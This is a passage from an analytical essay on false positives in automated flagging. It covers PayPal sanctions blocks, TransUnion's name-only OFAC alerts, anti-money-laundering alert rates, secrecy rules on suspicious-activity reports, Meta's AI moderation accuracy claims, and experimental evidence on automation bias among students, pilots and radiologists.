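The word "Palestine" apparently had a more lasting effect on ticket sales for a film festival. The Inquirer's *PayPal is blocking payments for Queer Cinema for Palestine Film Festival* found that PayPal had refused more than a dozen purchases, while card payments went through. Each buyer got the same email saying that PayPal had found a risk "during our review". In a recorded call, a support worker told the organiser that the problem was the word "Palestine" and that it made no difference that the event was in the United States. Neither of the charities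 due to receive the proceeds was on the sanctions list.

A PayPal spokesperson apologised and referred to sanctions screening in general terms. The support worker may have been guessing, and what she said may not have been company policy. The identical emails could mean that reviewers repeatedly confirmed the flags, or that software sent a standard message about a review nobody had done.

Fixing one block does not always prevent the next, as with some of Meta's repeat bans. A British company complained that PayPal had blocked or reversed payments after flagging them for compliance review. PayPal paid £900 in compensation and indicated that it had taken steps to prevent a recurrence. In June 2023 the company's director complained about more blocked or reversed payments, worth over £3,000, according to *DRN-4701404*, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles such disputes.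 The £900 is small compared with a base penalty of $125,000 for one wrongly permitted payment.

### The car buyer on the "terrorist list"

Name matching can also harm people who are not sending money. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. The dealership checked his TransUnion credit report, which had an alert on it. A salesman refused to sell him the car, and the dealership told him his name was on a "terrorist list".

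TransUnion had compared only Ramirez's first and last names with those on OFAC's list. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* (vLex), thousands of law-abiding Americans share both names with someone listed. Comparing birth dates would have cleared many of them. The Court said the alert marked a "potential match", but the wording on Ramirez's report, as quoted by JD Supra, was stronger: "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". The salesman could have looked for more information, since the list is public, but he could not tell from that wording that TransUnion had checked only the names.

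Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, and an appeals court reduced this to $40 million, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only 1,853 of them had suffered the concrete harm required to sue in federal court, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not sue over the inaccurate alerts because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor during the period in question.

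Four of the nine justices disagreed. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the violation of a person's private legal rights had traditionally been enough to bring a case. Under the majority's ruling, people with a false alert in their files may have to wait until it reaches somebody else before they can claim damages in federal court. The majority did not decide that matching on names alone was acceptable.

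Very few customers are under sanctions, so most name matches of this kind are likely to be coincidences. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, asked 19 of its members how often their screening of customers and wire transfers found a true match. The median in its paper *Getting to Effectiveness* was 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million, probably as a share of everything screened rather than of the alerts. Some banks had found no true matches among their customers.

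### How transaction monitoring works

Banks also look for money laundering, for which there is no list of forbidden names. Transaction monitoring software compares customers' activity with rules that describe suspicious patterns. One is structuring, in which someone splits up cash deposits to keep each below the amount the bank must report to the government, which is $10,000 in the United States. A restaurant that deposits about $9,000 in cash every few days could set off the rule without trying to hide anything.

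An alert then passes through several levels of staff. Many banks employ new graduates, often in offshore offices, to decide whether an alert needs a closer look, according to a study of transaction monitoring published by Swift, the international payments messaging network. A former investigator compared first-level work to "drinking from a fire hose". These analysts close the alert or pass it to more experienced investigators, who can look at a wider range of records and may combine several alerts into a case. If the bank decides the activity is suspicious, it sends a suspicious-activity report to the authorities. Otherwise it treats the alert as a false positive and stops work on it, as a diagram by PwC (2019) shows.

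US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A report records a suspicion and does not mean the customer has committed a crime.

### How many monitoring alerts are wrong

Specialists interviewed in 2020 for Swift's study most often estimated that 80 to 90 percent of alerts from conventional systems were false. They thought 2 to 10 percent led to a report. These are probably the best general estimates available, although they are several years old and rest on professionals' impressions. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says that FinCEN had too little information to estimate the work of reviewing alerts.

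People often quote a higher range of 90 to 95 percent, which seems to have come from consultants. Its likely origin is a September 2010 PwC paper about tuning monitoring systems, the oldest of the EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey publications that Swift's study used for its industry estimates. Researchers still repeat similar figures. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), for instance, attributes a rate above 95 percent to "industry estimates".

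The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or about four reports for every hundred alerts. Several alerts can contribute to one report, so these figures don't show that 96 percent of the alerts were wrong. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules burden banks.

An industry-wide rate hides a lot of variation. EY found that 14 percent of alerts in retail banking led to a report, but only 0.2 percent in capital markets did. Some narrower systems do far better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes an institution whose rules looked for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. The rules produced 211 alerts a month, and 61 percent were right. A new model produced 302 a month, and 89 percent were right. By those figures, wrong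 alerts fell from about 82 a month to about 33.

All of these rates depend on what counts as a wrong alert. In transaction monitoring, it usually means an alert that the bank's own investigators found neither unusual nor suspicious. A bank can often settle a sanctions match by checking identity documents, and fraud victims usually call to complain, but, as one specialist told Swift's researcher, "launderers don't leave a calling card". So if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert about a real launderer, the bank's statistics will count it as a false positive, and they will count a report on an innocent customer as a success.

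The high dismissal rates show that human reviewers routinely reject most of what a machine flags. They are much weaker evidence of whether the remaining flags are right. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks that kept track said that a median of 4 percent of their suspicious-activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The other reports were not necessarily wrong, because investigators may use a report without contacting the bank or may lack the time to pursue it. More than 87 percent of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing from a financial institution. Some reports clearly help, but neither figure measures the share of reported customers who had done nothing wrong.

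### Why a bank may be unable to explain

Customers usually cannot correct a mistaken report, because the bank must keep it secret. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy records. The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, or to disclose information that would reveal the report. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence, known as tipping off, for staff in regulated firms to disclose a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation.

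If a bank explained every account closure except those of customers it had reported, a customer who got no explanation could guess that they had been reported. A bank therefore has a reason to say little to everyone, including people whose accounts it closed over a missing document or an ordinary commercial decision. The restaurant owner in the earlier example could explain the cash deposits in a minute, but only if asked. An analyst can ask about a payment without mentioning a report, although a badly phrased question might reveal the suspicion.

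These laws protect suspicious-activity reports and the investigations that may follow. They do not generally prevent a payment firm from naming a word that its sanctions filter has caught. PayPal, for example, asked Plitman directly about "Iran". Its initial failure to tell Archie McPhee about "tardigrade" seems to have been due to company practice or poor communication.

### Notice and reasons when an account closes

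Since 28 April 2026 the UK has required banks and payment firms to explain more when they close an account. The rules also cover online payment processors, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025). For open-ended contracts made on or after that date, a firm must normally give at least 90 days' notice and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand the decision. It must also tell the customer how to complain and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. For older contracts the minimum is still two months' notice and the new duty to explain does not apply, so most existing customers gained little at first.

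Under *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, a firm does not have to give notice that it is ending a customer's contract if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the service in connection with a serious crime, or if it cannot complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires. When the duty to give notice or reasons conflicts with another law, such as the ban on tipping off, the other law prevails. An innocent customer can fall under the serious-crime exception if the evidence looked bad enough, and may then get neither the notice nor the reasons needed to challenge the suspicion.

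The Financial Ombudsman Service can still examine whether a closure was fair. In *DRN-5683282*, the ombudsman accepted that PayPal's terms let it limit an account permanently, but said the company must have a good reason. The new regulations deal with the end of a contract, so they would not have required PayPal to explain why it had stopped a single payment for an ornament.

US law has traditionally left most of this to the account agreement, which usually allows the bank to close an account without giving a reason. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that told federal regulators to act against banks that deny services because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business activities. The order concerns banks' motives, so it offers little help to someone whose bank has mistaken them for somebody else. It also did not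 itself give customers a general right to notice or an explanation.

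## The operators' case for automated flags

Companies have a good argument for using automated flags even though some will be wrong. Nobody could read everything people post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. If the number was 200 billion and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each piece, Meta would have needed about 1.1 million full-time reviewers. Even then, a threat or a scam would have stayed up until a reviewer reached it.

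Abuse that operators miss also has victims. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). More than 660,000 of these concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes adults asking children for sexual images. Some reports will be wrong, as Google's report on Mark was, but there is no serious doubt that the problem is large. Meta also removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them.

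Google says that its report of a single known image led police to someone who was abusing children in their care, and to the rescue of three children. In another of its examples, a report of pictures taken in a classroom helped the authorities find and protect two children. Google had never seen some of those pictures before, so fingerprints of known images would not have caught them. Google picked these examples, so they don't show how often a flag protects a child, but a higher threshold for flagging will miss some cases like them.

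Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the case that the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the pictures promptly. After the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, the first internal review removed a different post and missed both threats, which were found only in a second review. The PayPal employees who cleared a sanctioned customer six times made a similar error.

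### What Meta's precision figure measures

The companies' other defence is that wrong decisions are a small share of the total, but that share depends on which total they use. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the estimated share of the content Meta acted on that broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put average precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one action in every 11 or 12 was wrong.

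Meta said that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, and that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first divides them by everything people posted, including content that no software flagged, so it would fall if people posted more such content. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total, based on figures Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

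Meta's 91 percent precision isn't comparable to the 16 percent in the earlier invented example. The 16 percent described flags before anyone had reviewed them, while Meta's figure describes removals after whatever review the company gave them. Meta's figure also doesn't separate the mistakes that a reviewer confirmed from those that software made alone.

To estimate precision, Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes but says this typically doesn't affect the result. It also publishes a 95 percent confidence range, which accounts for chance in choosing the sample but not for labellers who all make the same mistake.

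Labellers can have a large effect on Meta's other statistics. In late 2025, its estimate of how common adult nudity was on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which altered how they labelled the samples.

A company can also reduce its mistakes by enforcing less. In January 2025 Meta began a series of changes meant to allow more speech. By August it reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. Social Media Today pointed out that the drop could reflect less enforcement overall.

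### Google's claim about known images

Google makes a stronger claim about a narrower kind of flag, one raised when an upload matches a confirmed abuse image. Jasper (2022), writing for Google in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, said this matching keeps Google's false positive rate "incredibly low" but gave no number. A false positive rate is normally the share of innocent items that a detector flags, and as in the base-rate example, it can be tiny even when most flags are wrong. The claim is still plausible for close matches to images that people have already checked, and Google says it reviews every fingerprint itself before adding it to its system.

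The claim about matching does not cover newly classified images, though about 90 percent of the imagery Google reports matches known material. In the same post, Jasper credits the combination of matching, AI and human reviewers with an "extremely low" false positive rate. That claim includes new images but is even vaguer. She also says that Google designed its systems to recognise harmless pictures, such as a child playing in the bath. Mark's photographs were new images, so the accuracy of matching has no bearing on his case. Accurate image identification also doesn't rule out mistakes about the user, since Google identified the images in Russo's case correctly but was still wrong about him.

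Jasper reports that Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over such material in the first half of 2022. Google has not given its accuracy rates, so the ones used here are invented. If nine-tenths of the suspensions involved known images and 99.9 percent of those were right, Google would have wrongly suspended 243 people over known images. If 95 percent of the suspensions over new images were right, it would have wrongly suspended another 1,350. Google could then truthfully say that more than 99 percent of its suspensions were correct, although one in 20 people suspended over a new image would be innocent.

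### Letting the models decide

Companies have usually defended automated flags by promising that people would check the difficult ones. A newer argument is that if these reviewers often confirm the software's mistakes and add some of their own, a better model should make more of the decisions and handle appeals too.

The argument is stronger now than when most filters only matched words. A reviewer's main advantage was knowledge that the software lacked, but a modern language model can recognise that gunpowder is also a tea. It can also read a user's whole explanation, and it doesn't get tired. Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that its newer systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with around 80 languages previously. In early tests, they caught twice as much content offering or seeking adult sexual services as its review teams did, and made over 60 percent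 fewer mistakes. They also stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. Catching takeovers early could also prevent some wrongful bans, because some owners have lost accounts after hackers took control of them.

Meta's plan also means less work for outside contractors from firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models have taken over about half of the review requests people used to handle, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same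 reporting, dates the initial change to 2025 and says Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says the models do the job better.

Meta also cut its own staff. The thousands of employees it laid off in 2026 included people who judged whether accounts broke the rules and who handled appeals, according to The Next Web, but Meta has not said how many. One employee told the Guardian that they went to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Employees also said that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, which contradicts Meta's account of the AI's strengths. These anonymous employees had seen colleagues lose their jobs and may be inclined to see the worst, but they may also see mistakes that don't show up in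 a company-wide average.

Meta has since become more cautious about replacing staff in general. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents did less than it had hoped. The plan covered far more than moderation, so the cancellation is only weak evidence about how well the models review posts.

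Meta made two different promises in March about the decisions people would still make. Its announcement said they would "play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), dated the same day, went further, saying expert teams would make "the final decision" on those appeals. People could play a key role just by writing the instructions for a model that decides. The second promise sounds like a person would rule on each case, though perhaps only after a model has rejected an earlier appeal. Neither promise clearly requires a person to approve the original ban.

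The Oversight Board accepts part of the companies' argument. It wants platforms to use advances in AI to make appeals more accurate, provided the review considers what the user has written, and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It thinks this matters most where one violation is enough for a permanent ban.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence that its models outperform people is its claim that the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. Meta gave these figures to the Financial Times in June 2026, and its spokesman Daniel Roberts repeated them in July. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave them to the Guardian in November, this time as averages from its "latest tests". The Decoder reports that Meta had meanwhile told staff to switch from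 Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe. In these statements, Meta also doesn't say what counts as a mistake or how large the test was.

The definition of a mistake makes a large difference. Suppose a test set contains 1,100 posts that break the rules. Human reviewers find 900 of them, miss 200 and remove 100 harmless posts. A model that catches 10 percent more violations finds 990 and misses 110. The table shows how many harmless posts the model could remove and still make "13 percent fewer mistakes".

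| What counts as the mistake figure | Wrong removals by people | Wrong removals by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong removals | 100 | 87 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 100 | 94 |
| Wrong removals plus missed violations | 100 | 151 |

In the second row, the share of removals that are wrong falls from 10 percent to 8.7 percent, but the model removes more posts overall. In the third, people make 300 mistakes and the model makes 261, even though it removes 50 percent more harmless posts than they did. This third reading is the least likely, because Meta lists the extra violations separately. On either of the other two readings, the model is better than the reviewers for both victims and innocent users, and less enforcement can't explain the result. But it still makes most of the wrong removals that people made.

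Reviewers could still catch many of the model's errors even if it clearly outperformed people on average. How many they could catch depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap, which a comparison of averages doesn't show. A reviewer who looked afresh at the model's removals could catch nearly all of its errors if people and the model wrongly remove different posts, but none if they wrongly remove the same ones.

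### Labels from people who saw the flag

Counting mistakes requires correct answers to compare decisions with. Meta says it compares its models' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but does not say whether those reviewers can see an earlier verdict. Labellers of the precision samples may also know the earlier verdict, because those samples contain only content that Meta has already acted on. Unless Meta mixes in other posts, a labeller who knows what the sample is for can infer the first decision.

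Suppose the marketplace from the earlier example flags 1,000 listings as explosives. Of these, 850 really are explosives, 50 are obviously harmless items such as history books, and 100 are gunpowder tea and other products that look suspicious when a word is highlighted. Reviewers who see the flags reject the 50 obvious mistakes and confirm the other 950. If the marketplace treats their decisions as the right answers, it will calculate that 95 percent of its flags were correct, when only 85 percent were.

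The marketplace then uses the same labels to choose between two new models.

| Model | Mistakes according to the labels | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the explosives and the tea | 0 | 100 |
| Removes only the explosives | 100 | 0 |

The worse model gets a perfect score, while the better one appears to have missed 100 violations. Adding a second labeller and a tiebreaker won't help if everyone sees the same highlighted word, because the first two labellers will agree and the listing will never reach the tiebreaker. According to The Decoder, Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions. A model trained this way could score well by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

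*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can change the answers treated as correct. Most of the 410 online workers in the experiment labelled quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each of 200 quotes and chose from 20 labels, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them picked it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

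The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' answers using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were identical both times. Workers who saw the suggestions applied one label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, to 19 quotes, up from 4 without them.

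How the screen presented the suggestions also mattered. All five workers agreed on only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them, but on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. An auditor could easily take that agreement as a sign of reliability. Workers with suggestions took no less time and failed basic comprehension checks about as often as the others, so rushing doesn't explain the difference.

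These were matters of interpretation, and the workers were not specialists, so the effect may be smaller for trained reviewers who apply a written rule. Some suggestions may also have improved the labels, since there was no independent right answer to check them against. But experts are also influenced. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter, Singh and colleagues, 2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw its suggestions. By contrast, students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. The size of the bias varies, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much it affects Meta's figures.

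Using a second model to supply the answers may not solve this. Schroeder and colleagues also tested Llama, a Meta model, which scored 0.44 against the unassisted workers' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's. The two models' labels matched each other more closely than either model's matched people's. If both models make the same mistakes, scoring one against the other will count those mistakes as correct.

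### From posts to permanent bans

Even a perfectly measured precision figure for posts would be a poor guide to the accuracy of permanent bans. In theory, strike systems make bans more accurate than single removals when errors are independent. If one strike in ten is wrong, the chance that three independent strikes are all wrong is one in 1,000. The tea seller's errors were not independent, because the same word triggered all three strikes. Once the first was wrong, the other two were very likely to be wrong as well. A ban for a single severe violation lacks even the protection of requiring several strikes.

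A serious problem with bans would barely lower a platform's average accuracy across all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts and permanently bans 100,000 accounts, and 92 percent of the removals are correct but only 70 percent of the bans are. It has wrongly banned 30,000 accounts, yet 91.8 percent of its decisions are correct. Averaging over time can also hide problems. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period", and Meta said its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent that quarter.

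The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, with separate totals for bans after one violation and bans after accumulated strikes. It also wants the single-violation bans broken down by rule. To find out how many bans are wrong, a platform would also have to have a sample rechecked by reviewers who can see the account's history and the owner's explanation, but not the original verdict.

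## The evidence that people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. It is the main reason to hide a machine's verdict from the person rechecking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an early definition of the bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If automation bias explains most confirmations, reviewers often have the evidence they need but don't use it.

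Deferring to the machine can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer upholds a flag on gunpowder tea. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out, as when a moderator scrolls past a listing for real explosives because the filter didn't flag it. Wrong bans come from errors of commission, but many experiments measure both.

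Complacency and anchoring can both lead a reviewer to confirm what the machine flagged. A complacent person checks a usually reliable machine too rarely, often because other tasks compete for attention. An anchored person looks at the evidence but stays too close to the first number or opinion they saw, whether or not it came from a machine. In the tea case, a complacent reviewer never opens the shop's page, while an anchored reviewer reads the brewing instructions there and still finds the listing more suspicious than they would have without the label "Explosives".

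Researchers disagree about how separate complacency, automation bias and anchoring are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe anchoring on a machine's advice as one part of automation bias, but measure it separately.

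### Undergraduates in a flight simulator

The most influential experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that its participants were 80 student volunteers who used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka adds in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, that they were undergraduates meeting a course requirement. People sometimes mistakenly describe them as flight crews, perhaps because Skitka called students working alone or in pairs "crews" in a later experiment.

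Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. For half the students, the aid announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

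Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65 percent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this very well. On average, the students thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so they underrated it and still followed it when it was wrong. Students who thought more of its instructions were bad followed fewer of them, and those who said it let them off-load responsibility followed more. But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have given answers that explained what they had already done.

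Despite these errors, the aided students did better overall. The table, based on Skitka's averages, shows where they gained and lost.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | about 83.7 |

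The 6 in the last column is inferred from the totals, which add up only if the unaided students got full credit for events on which they had no wrong instruction to follow. Students who used the aid therefore gained about 11 correct responses from it and lost about six.

That balance depends on how often the aid is right. Each correct announcement added about 0.13 correct responses on average, and each wrong instruction removed about 0.65. If the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would need to be right about five times for every wrong instruction for the gains to match the losses, even before counting the events it missed. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises about five wrong flags for every right one. Reviewers who followed its flags as readily as the students followed the aid would do far more harm than good. They might become more sceptical after seeing so many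 wrong flags, but only if they could tell the flags were wrong.

In a second experiment, 144 students did a similar task alone or in pairs. The second member of each pair also watched for events while doing multiplication problems. Pairs did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events than individuals. Across the whole experiment, students still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. This suggests that adding a second person may not catch what the first missed, although an appeal reviewer works separately and later, and usually without a competing task.

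### Pilots, prescribers and what they checked

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, who were used to cockpits with electronic displays. The researchers made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Since the researchers didn't assign that feeling at random, careful pilots may simply have been more likely to report it.

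The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who must give written reasons, as the Wolfsberg Group's standard for banks requires, could likewise honestly record evidence that was never on the screen. Written reasons are still useful, because somebody else can compare them with the file, but they don't prove that the reviewer checked it.

It is also hard to tell from a wrong decision what the person did with the evidence. Skitka distinguishes between two possibilities: the person may never have looked for it, or may have noticed it but given it less weight than the machine's information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, describes a third possibility, "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open information that shows the software is wrong but follow the software anyway. A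 company could use its logs to find out whether a reviewer opened a user's explanation, but not whether the reviewer took it in.

Checking the software's output seems to help. The prescribing paper cites research in which people who checked more made fewer errors of commission. *Check the box!*, an experiment on software that shortlists job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the output affected the quality of their decisions. Screening job applicants is more like reviewing accounts than flying a plane is.

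### Doctors reading scans with AI

Medical studies have an important advantage over the simulator experiments because their participants are usually trained for the task. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They found that software that advises clinicians generally improved overall performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

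The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. One measure counts "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician drops a correct answer after wrong advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the Goddard review found rates of 6 to 11 percent across various medical fields. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26 percent more likely. This is a relative increase, so doctors who got 20 cases in 100 wrong without advice would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

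*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan, they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI. These grades were correct for the first ten scans, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
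|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a scan look more suspicious than it was, an error similar to a wrong flag on an account or payment.

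Dratsch and colleagues, however, compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with readings done alone, so the gap between the columns overstates the damage from wrong suggestions if the right ones also helped. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have taught the radiologists to rely on the system just before it began making mistakes. Sánchez (2026) reviewed this and similar work in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large the harm is. In one of the studies covered, wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. But following the machine can also be right. In a large Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

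A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. The AI falsely marked an aneurysm in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

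Some of the false marks were on harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which an expert may recognize on sight. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study did worse, perhaps because a BI-RADS grade depends more on judgment. But the aneurysm study had so few readers that the difference could also be due to who happened to take part.

### How half a weight can produce a whole ban

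Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates on the screen. AI support improved their performance overall, but the study also found an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, counting cases in which wrong AI advice overturned an expert's initially correct answer. This figure can't be compared directly with the students' 65 percent, because Skitka counted every wrong instruction a student followed, even if the student might have made the same mistake without it.

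The experts did not need to abandon their own view to be influenced. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one.

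Giving weight to the machine's estimate may be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to give advice about 50 percent of the weight when it is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, but that people usually give it only about 30 percent. A pathologist who averages two decent estimates, their own and the machine's, will often get a more accurate one.

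A ban is a yes-or-no decision, though, so a partial shift in the reviewer's estimate can reverse it. Suppose a reviewer who saw only the account would estimate a 40 percent chance of a violation and reject the flag. The screen shows a score of "90%". Giving that score half the weight raises the estimate to 65 percent, and the ban stands. If the screen instead showed that only 16 percent of such flags are right, as in the base-rate example, the same reviewer would give that figure half the weight, arrive at 28 percent and lift the ban. In this case, the number on the screen is a bigger problem than the reviewer's willingness to take advice.

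More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence when confirming a flag is poor evidence that they reached the decision independently. Time pressure also increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), more directly tested how people oversee a machine. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some may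 therefore have followed the recommendations because they thought their employer would want them to, rather than because of automation bias.

### People who overruled the machine

Like the PayPal employees who overruled the sanctions filter, experts in other jobs have often resisted or ignored a machine's score.

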